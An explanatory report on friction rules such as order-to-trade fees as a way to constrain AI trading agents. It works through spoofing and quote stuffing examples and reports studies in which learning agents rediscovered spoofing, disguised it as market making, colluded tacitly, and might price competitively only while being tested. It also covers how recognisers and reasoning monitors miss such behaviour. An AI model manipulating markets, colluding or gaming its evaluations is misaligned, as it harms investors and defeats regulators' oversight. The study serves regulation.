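# Friction rules that constrain AI agents without needing to understand them

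## How algorithms manipulate markets, and what a friction rule is

A friction rule makes some actions in a shared environment slower, rarer, more expensive or harder to reverse for everyone, whatever their intent. Examples include a fee on each cancelled order and a short delay on every incoming message. Friction rules are a candidate for constraining AI agents because the operator of a market or platform can apply them without knowing how an agent reasons. Most of the experience with them comes from financial exchanges, where software now does much of the trading. *Ultra-Fast Activity and Intraday Market Quality* (Cartea, Payne and colleagues, 2018) cites an industry estimate that high-frequency trading programs, which react far faster than any person can, took part in over half of US share trades in 2012. Some of these programs manipulate prices, while others legally profit at the expense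 of slower traders.

### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of all waiting limit orders. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a set quantity at a stated price or better. It waits until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. Take an imaginary share with six waiting orders:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.04 | 500 |
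| Sell | $10.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 500 |

The bid is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy, here $10.00, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, here $10.02. The bid-ask spread is the gap between them, 2 cents, and the midpoint is $10.01. Depth is the quantity waiting at or near the best prices. This book has 200 shares at the bid and 200 at the ask, with 1,000 on each side in all. An investor who wants 200 shares at once pays $10.02 each. An investor who wants 500 must also take the 300 offered at $10.03 and pays $10.026 on average, so a shallow book costs large traders money even when the spread is narrow.

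Suppose a market maker posted both the $10.00 buy order and the $10.02 sell order. If one investor sells it 100 shares and another buys 100 from it, the market maker earns $2 without needing an opinion about the company. But it can lose money when the price moves. Say good news lifts the value of a share to $10.10. Anyone who reacts before the market maker does can buy its 200 shares at $10.02. That costs the market maker 8 cents a share, or $16, which is what it earns from eight such pairs of trades. Economists call a market maker's loss to a better-informed or faster trader "adverse selection."

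A market maker can protect itself by cancelling quickly or by quoting a wider spread, which every investor pays for. Heavy cancellation is therefore a normal part of honest trading. In *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, a review for the UK government's Foresight project, Farmer and Skouras put the usual ratio of order messages (new orders, changes and cancellations) to trades at 20:1 to 40:1 in liquid markets where high-frequency traders dominate.

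### Four harmful strategies

Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that others misread supply or demand. In the order book above, suppose a spoofer wants 200 shares without paying $10.02 each. It posts a genuine order to buy 200 at $10.00, then offers 5,000 shares for sale at $10.01. The book now shows 6,000 shares for sale and orders to buy only 1,200, so the price looks likely to fall. The market maker withdraws its bid and reposts it lower. A nervous holder sells 200 shares to the spoofer at $10.00, and the spoofer immediately cancels the 5,000-share order. It has saved $4. The spoofer can then use the same trick in reverse to sell at the top of the spread.

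The sums are small, so a spoofer has to repeat the strategy many times, and cancel quickly each time because a real buyer might take the 5,000 shares. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of spoofing in the United States, ran such a program in commodity futures. It placed more than 450,000 large orders in about ten weeks for a profit of roughly $1.4 million, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Michael Coscia*. That is about $3 per large order. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 0.08 percent of the large orders were filled, compared with 35.61 percent of the small ones, according to *'Spoofing' Conviction Upheld* (Daly, Stein and colleagues, 2017). Large banks have also spoofed. US regulators fined JPMorgan Chase $920 million in 2020 for eight years of spoofing in precious metals and Treasury markets, according to Williams and Skrzypacz, who built an economic model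 of the practice.

Quote stuffing floods an exchange with messages that other traders' computers must process. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) describes it as entering large numbers of orders, updates or cancellations to create uncertainty, slow other participants down or camouflage one's own strategy. For example, a trader might post and cancel an order for 100 shares at $9.97 ten thousand times in a second. The bid and ask don't move, but everyone else's software has 20,000 extra messages to process. If the market maker's system falls behind when the good news arrives, its $10.02 offer stays up too long and the stuffer collects the $16. The strategy depends on the number of messages. In *Quote Stuffing* (2016), Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness found that over 74 percent of securities listed on US exchanges had at least one episode during 2010,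 and that trading costs and short-term volatility were higher during the episodes. However, they identified these episodes from bursts of intense quoting, which don't show why traders sent the messages.

The trader who takes the $10.02 offer after the news is sniping, which means trading against a quote that has just become outdated before its owner can withdraw it. Sniping takes one order and no cancellations, but that order has to arrive first. Farmer and Skouras point out that only relative speed matters. A faster market maker saves exactly what the sniper would have gained, so both keep spending on faster equipment and neither ends up ahead. Farmer and Skouras collect estimates of the worldwide profits from such aggressive trading, which range from $1.5 billion to $21 billion a year, and they think even these are too low.

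It is debatable whether sniping is wrong. The sniper deceives nobody, the trade moves the price towards its new value, and the Commission's long list of manipulative practices does not include it. The argument that it is harmful is that market makers recover their losses by widening spreads, which raises costs for investors who were never in the race.

Pushing the closing price, known as marking the close, requires actual trades in the last moments of the day. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays out on 100,000 shares at the closing price, and that the last trade sets that price. Two seconds before trading ends, the trader buys all 1,000 shares on sale, so the closing price is $10.04 instead of the $10.01 midpoint. The contract gains $3,000 in value. The shares cost $10,033 in total, so the trader loses $33 on them even if they sell for only $10.00 each the next morning.

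Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm, committed to trade in Nasdaq's closing auction, built up the opposite position in the ordinary market, and timed its last purchases or sales to move the auction price in its favour. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2014), over about six months of 2009 Athena's trades made up more than 70 percent of Nasdaq volume in the affected stocks in the final seconds of trading. The firm paid $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

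### What spoofing costs other traders

The damage from spoofing is hard to measure because spoofers choose which stocks to target. If they prefer stocks with wide spreads, spoofing and wide spreads will appear together even if spoofing does no harm. To address this, Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, used an outside event that they argue changed only the amount of spoofing.

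Their data cover 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011 and include a masked identity for every trader, which is rare. They counted an order as a spoof if the trader had priced it more aggressively than the best existing order on its side and had placed a smaller genuine order on the opposite side within the previous second. The trader also had to cancel the suspect order within a second of the genuine order's execution or withdrawal, and make no trade in the suspect order's direction during the second it was placed. Stocks averaged 128 attempts a day, about 5 of them successful, but the median was 4 attempts and no successes.

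The outside events were 12 SEC litigation releases, which are public notices of charges, injunctions or judgments in manipulation cases. Some of the Canadian stocks also trade in the United States, so the SEC can pursue people who manipulate them, but it can't do this for stocks listed only in Canada. In the five days after a release, spoofing in the cross-listed stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to the Canada-only stocks. The estimates of spoofing's effects are based only on this drop.

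A one-standard-deviation increase in spoofing, about 13 more successful spoofs per stock per day, raised the volatility of one-minute returns by 12 percent and the effective spread by 65 percent (92 percent if the logarithmic coefficient is converted exactly). The effective spread measures the cost of real trades as twice the distance between the price a trader gets and the midpoint of the best bid and ask prices. Five-minute volatility and the quoted spread did not change significantly.

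The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Successful spoofs made up about 0.002 percent of order volume in the sample, which is very little to move trading costs by two thirds. The estimate also extrapolates, because the releases shifted spoofing by only a fifth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a change of about 12 percent in effective spreads. The releases also concerned stock manipulation in general, and one announced charges against four people for inflating the prices of two tiny companies. If such news deterred other kinds of manipulator, the method also attributes their damage to spoofing, and the authors accept that no test can rule this out.

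The researchers checked whether their filters had caught honest market makers by mistake. Market making was associated with lower volatility and narrower spreads, the opposite of the pattern for the activity they flagged, so this seems to be a minor concern.

### Rules about intent, inspection of code, and friction

The law mostly identifies spoofing by the trader's intent. The US Commodity Exchange Act, as quoted in Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017), treats a bid or offer as spoofing if the trader makes it "with the intent to cancel" before anyone can trade against it. A market maker may legally cancel thousands of orders a day if it was willing to trade on each one when it posted it. European rules are similar. The Commission's revised list, in *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), still describes spoofing as involving orders "with no intention to be executed".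 The list took effect on 5 August 2026, the date A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026) gave in advance.

Coscia challenged this dependence on intent. A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction* describes his argument that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his purpose from theirs. The appeal court rejected this argument. Davis Polk (2017) explains that the court relied on evidence of intent from the algorithm. The conditions under which the program cancelled its large orders were consistent with a design to cancel them whenever they risked being executed, and the programmer testified about how it worked.

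So the court could inspect the algorithm, which is the other familiar way of policing software. Inspection worked because a person had written down the cancellation conditions and could answer questions about them. Software that learns its strategy by trial and reward may have no written conditions to read and no author who can explain them.

To enforce a friction rule, an exchange only has to count messages, time them or charge for them. It doesn't need to establish a trader's purpose or see any code. The same statistic can be used in a rule about intent or in a friction rule. The Commission treats a high ratio of cancelled orders as a possible sign of spoofing, which an investigator must then interpret, whereas a fee that rises with that ratio is a friction rule and applies automatically. The drawback is that a friction rule burdens honest market makers every day, while a correctly enforced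 rule about intent requires very little of them beyond keeping records.

### When a friction separates harmful from honest use

Whether that cost is worth imposing depends on how often each side needs the restricted action. Let *f* be the cost that the rule adds to each such action, and *n* the number of them a strategy needs. The rule works when both of these hold:

- *n*_harmful × *f* > gain from harm
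- *n*_honest × *f* < gain from honest use

Dividing by *n* shows that *f* must be greater than the harmful gain per action and less than the honest gain per action. If the harmful gain per action is larger than the honest gain, no value of *f* meets both conditions.

A fee on cancellations passes this test against the quote stuffer described earlier. The stuffer cancels 10,000 orders to win $16, or 0.16 cents per cancellation. At 30 messages per trade, the middle of Farmer and Skouras's range, the market maker cancels about 14 orders for every trade. It earns about $1 per trade before losses to snipers (half of a $2 round trip), or about 7 cents per cancellation. Any fee between 0.16 and 7 cents would therefore make stuffing unprofitable while leaving the market maker part of its $1. At 1 cent, the stuffer would pay $100 to win $16, so it gives up. The market maker pays 14 cents out of each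 dollar, stays in business and probably widens its spread a little.

The same fee does not stop the sniper, who cancels no orders and so pays nothing. It also charges the market maker for withdrawing the quotes that the sniper could exploit. A fee on every order would not work either, because it would have to exceed $16 and the market maker earns only $1 a trade. Friction can also take the form of a delay. A delay just long enough for the market maker to withdraw its quote costs the sniper the whole $16 and costs a pension fund almost nothing. The rule is the same for everyone, but *f* differs because only the sniper's profit depends on being first.

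Coscia's case is harder than either. He made about $3 per large order, so a cancellation fee would have had to exceed $3 to stop him. A market maker cancelling 14 orders per trade would then need to earn about $44 on each trade to cover the fee. Futures trades are bigger than 100 shares of a $10 stock, but $44 per trade is still a heavy burden. A fee only on large orders cancelled within a second would work better. Daly and colleagues report that only 0.57 percent of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, against 65 percent of those from other high-frequency traders. The fee would therefore have hit nearly all of his large orders and at most about a third of theirs.

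The condition also treats *n* as fixed, but traders choose it. A spoofer who faces a charge per order can post one fake order for 5,000 shares instead of fifty orders for 100 shares each. Any estimate based on past behaviour will therefore overstate how well the rule works.

### Three outcomes that studies measure

Evaluations of friction rules report three different things: message traffic, market quality and manipulation. Traffic is the number of orders and cancellations. Market quality covers spreads, depth, volatility and how closely prices follow information. Manipulation, the conduct the rule is supposed to stop, is the hardest to observe because researchers usually need to know which trader sent which order and seldom get that data.

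Order traffic alone is poor evidence of manipulation. Cartea and colleagues counted, minute by minute, the orders in 120 stocks that traders posted on Nasdaq and cancelled within 100 milliseconds. More of this activity was associated with worse market quality. In March 2013, an increase of one standard deviation came with quoted spreads that were 4.8 percent wider on average. They then marked minutes with exceptionally many such orders as possible quote stuffing, but nearly 24 percent of all minutes in 2013 qualified, far too many to be exceptional. The link with wider spreads also held outside those minutes. It is impossible to tell from their data who sent the orders or why. Fast cancellation might be manipulation, market makers reacting to better-informed traders, or competition among market makers.

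Attempted spoofs made up about 0.05 percent of order volume in the Canadian data, so eliminating them all would not visibly change an exchange's traffic, and an exchange could halve its traffic without removing any of them. Spreads can also be a misleading measure of manipulation, because a fee that drives out both spoofers and market makers may widen spreads even as manipulation falls.

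## Why learning agents are hard to police by intent

US authorities must meet a higher standard to prove a spoofer's intent to cancel in criminal cases than in civil ones, as Thomson Reuters' *Spoofing* (2019) explains. In a civil case, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, must show some degree of intent "beyond recklessness". In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person spoofed knowingly. The CFTC still brings civil cases against people. In May 2026 it settled with a trader over about 50 alleged spoofs in Treasury futures between January and September 2019, according to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026).

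A test of intent works when a person chose the strategy. A learning agent is software that finds its strategy by trial and reward or with a trained model. Suppose a firm instructs such an agent to maximise profit and lets it place and cancel orders. With enough practice, the agent learns to post large orders and then cancel them because doing so has been profitable. Nobody at the firm chose this strategy, and the program may contain only numerical estimates of what each action earns.

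The firm may have been careless, but the CFTC's guidance excludes reckless trading from spoofing, and Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, infers that accidental spoofing by a learning agent may therefore not be a violation. The CFTC can still charge a firm that fails to supervise its traders adequately, even when nobody can prove intent, according to the Risk.net article *CFTC puts new spin on spoofing cases*. This only partly solves the problem, because a supervisor can only stop manipulation that somebody has recognised, and recognising it is difficult.

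### Agents that found manipulation by seeking profit

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) describes an early experiment in which a simulated trader was given ready-made manipulative actions alongside honest ones. The trader only had to learn when manipulation was profitable, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would invent manipulation itself.

Byrd removed the ready-made actions. The simulated market contained 1,000 simple traders with private estimates of a share's value, and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the balance of orders in the book. Byrd first added a hand-coded spoofer. It bought shares, posted large buy orders just below the best bid and waited for the fast traders to treat them as demand. Once the price rose, it sold its shares and cancelled the orders. The strategy was profitable, and the fast traders lost money.

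Byrd then trained a recogniser, a neural network that scores a run of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The data set contained 2.6 million such runs, about 3 percent of them produced by the spoofer. The network's only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or sell side. On the 20 percent of the data that Byrd held back for testing, the recogniser missed one of about 16,900 spoofing runs and flagged 36 honest runs as spoofing.

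Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learning agent. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of what each action earns in each situation and updates it after every step. The agent's reward was its trading profit minus a small charge per message. It could buy, sell, post a buy order slightly below the market, cancel or refresh that order, or do nothing. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, tested it on ten more, and repeated this ten times.

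| Trader | Average daily profit | Recogniser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner unable to post or cancel waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Hand-coded spoofing strategy | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learner steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |
| Learner with a reduced reward for suspicious trades | $19,987 | 0.072 |

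The unrestricted learner had rediscovered spoofing, and earned more from it than the hand-coded strategy did. The last two rows show the results when Byrd used the recogniser to discourage spoofing. One method made the learner less likely to choose actions that would make its recent history look like spoofing. The other multiplied the reward from each profitable sale by one minus the recogniser's score, so a sale with a score of 0.9 kept a tenth of its reward. These learners earned 65 and 68 percent less than the unrestricted learner, respectively. They also avoided its rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when somebody traded against the fake orders. Even so, few firms would voluntarily give up two thirds of their profit.

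Byrd treats a low score as the absence of spoofing, so the result depends on how well the recogniser detects it. The other traders' losses suggest that some manipulation may have survived. Multiplied by the number of traders, Byrd's averages give total daily losses for the ten fast traders of about $7 million with the unrestricted learner in the market, about $770,000 with the steered learner, and $13,000 with the honest strategy. The steered learner also earned 42 times as much as the honest strategy. It may have found a legitimate use for its extra actions, or a kind of manipulation that the recogniser had never encountered.

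The learner that couldn't place waiting orders could not spoof at all, so no system had to recognise spoofing to stop it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, reaches the same conclusion, that the agent could discover spoofing as long as it could place and cancel limit orders. Market makers can't work without limit orders, however, so a total ban on these orders would do far too much harm. A friction rule is milder because it leaves the action available at a higher cost.

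In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) asked how much data an agent needs to discover manipulation through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. Their market is only a formula for how trades move the price, with no order book or other traders. Buying *v* units raises the price permanently by *θ* × *v*^0.1, where *θ* is a constant, and selling lowers it by the same formula. Because the exponent is small, the number of trades affects the price much more than their size. Twenty purchases of one unit raise the price by 20*θ*, while a single sale of 20 units lowers it by only about 1.35*θ*. A trader can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything near the top. This strategy is profitable if the trades are small enough, because each trade also has a cost that grows with the square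 of its size.

The agent trained on 500 practice episodes of 21 steps each and learned to buy for 20 steps and sell on the last. At medium volatility, it made a small but statistically significant average profit in 1,000 tests. A conventional program using the correct formula, with constants estimated from 500 sample executions, lost money. With 5,000 samples, the program earned about a fifth as much as the agent, although it did better than the agent at low volatility.

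However, the researchers had built much of this strategy into the set-up. The formula guarantees that a profitable manipulation exists. The agent had to finish each episode with no shares, so it had to sell whatever it bought. The reward at each step was the price times the quantity bought, minus a trading cost, which rewarded the agent just for buying. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first. It only had to learn how much to trade at each step. At the highest volatility, which the researchers set from Microsoft's share price, neither the agent nor any other method made a significant profit. The study is good evidence that an agent can exploit an existing weakness with little data, but poor evidence that it would discover manipulation in a real market.

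### Two routes to tacit collusion

Tacit collusion keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, and it may leave no trace as recognisable as the pattern of orders in spoofing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a version of it in a simulated market where a few speculators know what an asset is worth. Trading heavily on this knowledge moves the price towards the true value and uses up the profit. The speculators earn more in total if they all trade gently, but each could gain by trading heavily while the others hold back. Each speculator was a separate Q-learning program, and the programs settled on gentle trading without communicating.

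The programs learned to trade gently in one of two ways, the first of which relies on the threat of punishment. When there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news, a large price move shows that somebody traded heavily. The programs learned to respond to such a move by trading heavily too, which removes the gain from trading heavily while the others hold back. An investigator with access to a program could find this in its table, which would prescribe gentle trading after a moderate price move and heavy trading after a large one.

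The other route is a shared learning bias, which appears when random trading is heavy. Suppose gentle trading earns $1 and heavy trading earns $2 on average, but other people's random orders turn each heavy trade into either a $12 gain or an $8 loss. A program that loses $8 on its first heavy trade gives heavy trading a low estimate and goes back to gentle trading. It rarely tries heavy trading again, so the estimate stays wrong. A program that starts with the $12 gain repeats the trade and soon corrects its estimate downwards. Mistakes that discourage heavy trading therefore last longer than mistakes that encourage it. Programs that all learn this way end up trading gently, and each profits because the others make the same mistake.

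In this second case, an investigator would find no plan. No program reacts to its rivals or threatens them. Each has underestimated one of its options, and its records would show a preference for small orders, which is legal. Antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and Dou and colleagues argue that it misses both cases. Yet both made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. A fee on cancellations would not help against the learning bias either, since placing small orders doesn't require cancelling any.

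Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the behaviour "collusion" because the word means a secret agreement, and by the researchers' own account there was no agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias may not count as collusion under the definition in earlier research. Brown's point matters for deciding whether anyone is liable, but investors trade at worse prices with or without an agreement.

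### What training teaches language-model agents

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also set prices and trade. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether language-model agents punish rivals who undercut them. Their audit copies a running market, forces one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compares the rival's behaviour in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced seller drops to 1.63, a rival that then drops to 1.63 only in the copy has responded by matching the full cut.

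They used the audit on small language models that they had trained to set prices for profit. The results depended on the training partner:

- Models that trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored their rival.
- Models that trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high.
- Models that trained against a rival that often undercut them by 10 to 25 percent learned to match its cuts.

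Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with its own copy. Pairs that had trained against the copying rival charged about twice their costs and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit, as did most pairs that had trained against the undercutting rival. But only the second group responded to a 10 percent price cut. In four of nine training runs, the response was strong enough to make the cut unprofitable, so these models could enforce a cartel although nobody had trained them to.

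A price war against the undercutting rival would have earned the models even more, but they almost never tried one, doing so only 5 to 23 times per run in roughly 40,000 opportunities, and none learned it. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war, the models learned it, though mostly for the situations in which they had practised it. So an agent's strategy depends on which opponents it trained against and what it happened to try, as well as on the goal its owner gave it. These were very small models, and larger ones may explore more. Among the untrained models, some of them much larger, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 clearly punished rivals in the pricing game, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

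The audit also supports the learning-bias account. Tran and Yu built Q-learning traders like those of Dou and colleagues, and these closed 86 percent of the gap between competitive and cartel trading. But when one of them traded more heavily, no rival reacted, and the extra trading was profitable.

### Recognisers, audits, written reasoning and certification

A recogniser catches behaviour that resembles its training examples, and it can work without access to the agent. However, it can miss new strategies and flag honest behaviour. *The Agentic Regulator* describes an experiment in which a trading model learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as market making. Byrd's recogniser rarely raised false alarms, but its test data came from the same simulated traders as its training data. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that a trained recogniser flagged 15 percent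 of the sessions of a large, honest market maker. If a real exchange had that false alarm rate and investigated every flag, it would mostly be investigating innocent firms.

Nandi and colleagues also found reassuring results when they gave two of Anthropic's Claude models honest tasks, either buying a set quantity or making a market, in 1,680 simulated sessions. No session triggered an alert for a spoofing-like pattern. The only alerts were for agents trading against their own orders, and these stopped when the simulator rejected orders that would cause such trades. Zero alerts can therefore reflect the controls around an agent rather than its behaviour. The sessions also lasted only 12 minutes, and unlike Byrd's learner, the models had not been trained on trading profits.

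Tran and Yu's audit can detect punishment that nobody planned and that doesn't show up in price records. By design, it does not count a learning bias as collusion, because nobody is enforcing anything, even though customers may still pay too much. It can also miss an agent that punishes only large or lasting price cuts. The auditor must be able to copy the market and the agents, which is difficult once the agents are trading for competing firms.

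Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can catch an agent that spells out a plan to collude. But it can miss changes in how competitively an agent sets prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested this on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 by altering the model's internal activity to make its pricing more or less competitive. The model's profits ranged from 1 percent to 78 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Another model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout, and a panel of seven models did no better at tracking the change.

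This was an artificial intervention, so it shows that reasoning and behaviour can differ, but not that they usually do. Tran and Yu found the opposite mismatch without tampering. Their agents built on freely downloadable models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of responses, but did not retaliate. A regulator relying on the text could therefore accuse harmless agents as well as miss harmful ones.

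The certification paper argues that firms should have to prove good behaviour before an agent may make market decisions, because neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's reasoning is reliable evidence of it. In the paper's main experiment, two copies of the DeepSeek model were told to maximise profit and set prices against each other. They charged $1.67 on average, between the competitive price of $1.47 and the monopoly price of $1.93. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price to $1.90 and reduced profits. Similar instructions worked better with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the failure may be specific to weaker models.

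Under the proposal, examiners would place an agent in representative markets with several kinds of competitors and decide whether to certify it based on its prices and profits. They would keep the tests secret and change them often. Any later change to the agent's standing instructions or training would void the certificate. This approach would catch a learning bias because examiners would judge outcomes and would not need to find a plan or threat. But an agent might recognise the test and price competitively only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions during official tests. An agent that keeps learning from the market would also need a new certificate after every update, which seems impractical for the agents that cause the most concern.

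### Whether simulated markets exaggerate the danger

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, which critics say overstate the risk. Pricing games leave out changing demand, cost differences, new competitors and regulators. In Byrd's market, the ten fast traders follow a fixed rule and keep relying on the order book while they lose $7 million a day, whereas a real firm would change its software.

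The certification paper replies that nobody can measure collusive profits directly in a real market, because nobody knows the true demand, so rejecting simulations would mean giving up on oversight. It adds that real markets have features that help firms collude, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. The difficulty of measuring real markets is a good reason to run simulations, but it does not make their numbers accurate. Realism also does not always make collusion easier. Random price movements, which every real market has, eliminated the significant profits of Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent and prevented collusion through punishment in Dou and colleagues' model. But they strengthen the learning bias, the route to collusion that leaves an investigator nothing to find.

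## Fees and caps on orders relative to trades

In 2005, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced a fee for traders who sent many orders but completed few trades. It is the earliest example in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas. India, Italy, Canada and Norway adopted similar charges between 2009 and 2012, and economists have studied the effects in each country.

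### The formula and its design choices

Order-to-trade ratio = (new orders + changes + cancellations) ÷ trades

A trader who posts 30 orders, cancels 28 and trades on the other two has sent 58 messages for two trades, a ratio of 29:1. Most fees apply only above a threshold. If the threshold is *R* and the charge per extra message is *c*, the trader owes:

Fee = *c* × (messages − *R* × trades), or nothing if the result is negative

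Each trade therefore pays for *R* free messages.

Friederich and Payne set out the choices in designing an order-to-trade ratio in the Government Office for Science's July 2012 pilot study, *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*. An exchange must first decide which messages to count. Milan counted only new orders, while the US exchange Direct Edge also counted changes and cancellations. The threshold is harder to choose, because a market maker in a rarely traded share may update its quotes hundreds of times between trades. Milan set 100:1 for most shares and 40:1 for the least traded, and a committee of the European Parliament suggested 250:1. The exchange must also choose the period over which it calculates the ratio, because a monthly ratio lets a firm offset a burst of orders with quieter days, which a daily ratio prevents. It can also exempt some orders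 or traders.

| Fee | What counts | Charge | Period | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, October 2009 | All orders in share derivatives | Rises with the ratio | Day | None |
| Canada, April 2012 | All messages and trades | About $0.00022 per message and $0.055 per trade | Month | Some for registered market makers |
| Italy, April 2012 | New orders above 100 per trade | €0.01 to €0.025 per order, up to €1,000 a day | Day | None |
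| India, July 2012 | Orders from algorithms in share derivatives | Applies to high ratios | Day | Market makers, and orders within 1 percent of the last price |
| Oslo, September 2012 | Messages above 70 per trade | NOK 0.05 per message | Month | Orders that rest for over a second, and changes that improve price or volume |

The right choices depend on the fee's purpose. Some trading firms supported these fees to discourage badly written programs that waste an exchange's capacity. Regulators also hoped to prevent manipulation. Friederich and Payne warn in their pilot study that these are different goals and that an exchange should state which one it is pursuing.

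### What a market maker pays

Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, give figures for the heaviest users of messages on the Toronto Stock Exchange. On average, each sent 250,000 messages and took part in about 5,000 trades a day, a ratio of 50:1. At the Canadian rates for April 2012, such a trader owed:

- 250,000 × $0.00022 = $55 for messages
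- 5,000 × $0.055 = $275 for trades

The total is $330 a day. The previous system, which charged only for trades, would have charged about $110. Only a quarter of the increase comes from the charge on messages. The new total is 6.6 cents per trade, whereas the exchange paid a rebate of 62 to 64 cents when a typical limit order for 200 shares traded.

The same trader would pay nothing in Milan or Oslo, because its ratio is below both thresholds. Suppose a busier market maker posts 600,000 new orders a day for its 5,000 trades. In Milan, the first 500,000 are free and the other 100,000 cost €0.01 each, which reaches the €1,000 maximum. Any further orders that day are free, so the fee no longer deters the heaviest users. In Oslo, 350,000 orders are free and the other 250,000 would cost NOK 12,500, or roughly €1,700. But if half of the orders rest for more than a second, only 300,000 count and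 the market maker owes nothing.

### Why the ratio misses spoofing

A spoofer might post one genuine order to buy and five large orders to sell, then cancel the five once somebody trades against the genuine order. The Canadian fee would cost the spoofer less than 6 cents. Six orders and five cancellations for one trade give a ratio of 11:1, which is below Farmer and Skouras's usual range of 20:1 to 40:1, so by this measure the spoofer looks less suspicious than an honest market maker. A fee threshold low enough to apply to the spoofer would also apply to most market makers.

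Coscia, the convicted spoofer, would probably have stayed under the thresholds as well. Almost none of his large orders and just over a third of his small ones led to trades. If he cancelled every order that did not trade, his ratio was about 10:1 with equal numbers of large and small orders, or about 21:1 with three large orders for every small one. Order size also doesn't affect the ratio, so a fake order for 5,000 shares counts the same as a genuine order for 100.

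Quote stuffing is different because it depends on volume. A stuffer who posts and cancels 10,000 orders to win one $16 trade has an order-to-trade ratio of about 20,000:1. Milan's fee would come to at least €99, far more than the gain. A cap of 1,000 messages a second per trader would also stop most of the burst, but it would let the spoofer's 11 messages through. A minimum resting time is a more direct threat to the spoofer because real buyers could fill the fake orders before the spoofer was allowed to cancel them.

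Even a stuffer has two ways around a ratio. One is to make tiny trades, as some exchanges warned when the European Union consulted on these rules. In Milan, 100 trades would cover the 10,000 orders. If the spread is 2 cents, each one-share trade costs 1 cent relative to the midpoint, so the stuffer could avoid the fee for about $1 plus commissions. Oslo anticipated this by not counting executed orders worth less than NOK 500, about $87 at the time. At $10 a share, the stuffer would need around 143 trades of nine shares each, costing about $13, most of the $16.

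A firm can also hide a burst of orders among its other trading. The Milan exchange calculated a single ratio of orders to trades for all of a firm's trading in about 250 shares. A firm that completes 5,000 trades a day can place 500,000 orders without a fee, so an extra 10,000 in one second may cost it nothing. A cap on orders per second would still limit the burst.

### What happened in Italy and Canada

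Besides spreads and depth, the studies measure price impact, or how far a trade moves the price. Spreads are often expressed in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

| Fee | Comparison | Message traffic | Spreads | Other liquidity measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2012 | 51 Italian shares and 51 similar shares elsewhere in Europe, two months before and after | Average ratio fell from between 30:1 and 200:1 to 10:1 or less | No significant change | Depth down 20 to 30 percent, price impact up about 45 percent |
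| Canada, 2012 | 248 companies in March and April, with no unaffected group | Messages down about 30 percent | Up 9 percent | Price impact up |
| Oslo, 2012 | Shares with high and low ratios, May and September | No significant change in the ratio for affected shares | No significant change | No significant change |
| India, 2009 | Futures on 39 shares and 39 similar shares without futures, up to three months before and after | Ratio down 4.2 from 25.8 | Quoted half-spread down 5.8 basis points from about 19 | Depth up 14 to 15 percent |
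| India, 2012 | Futures on 41 shares and 41 similar shares without futures, three months before and after | No significant change in the ratio | Quoted half-spread down 4.1 basis points from about 17 | No significant change in depth |

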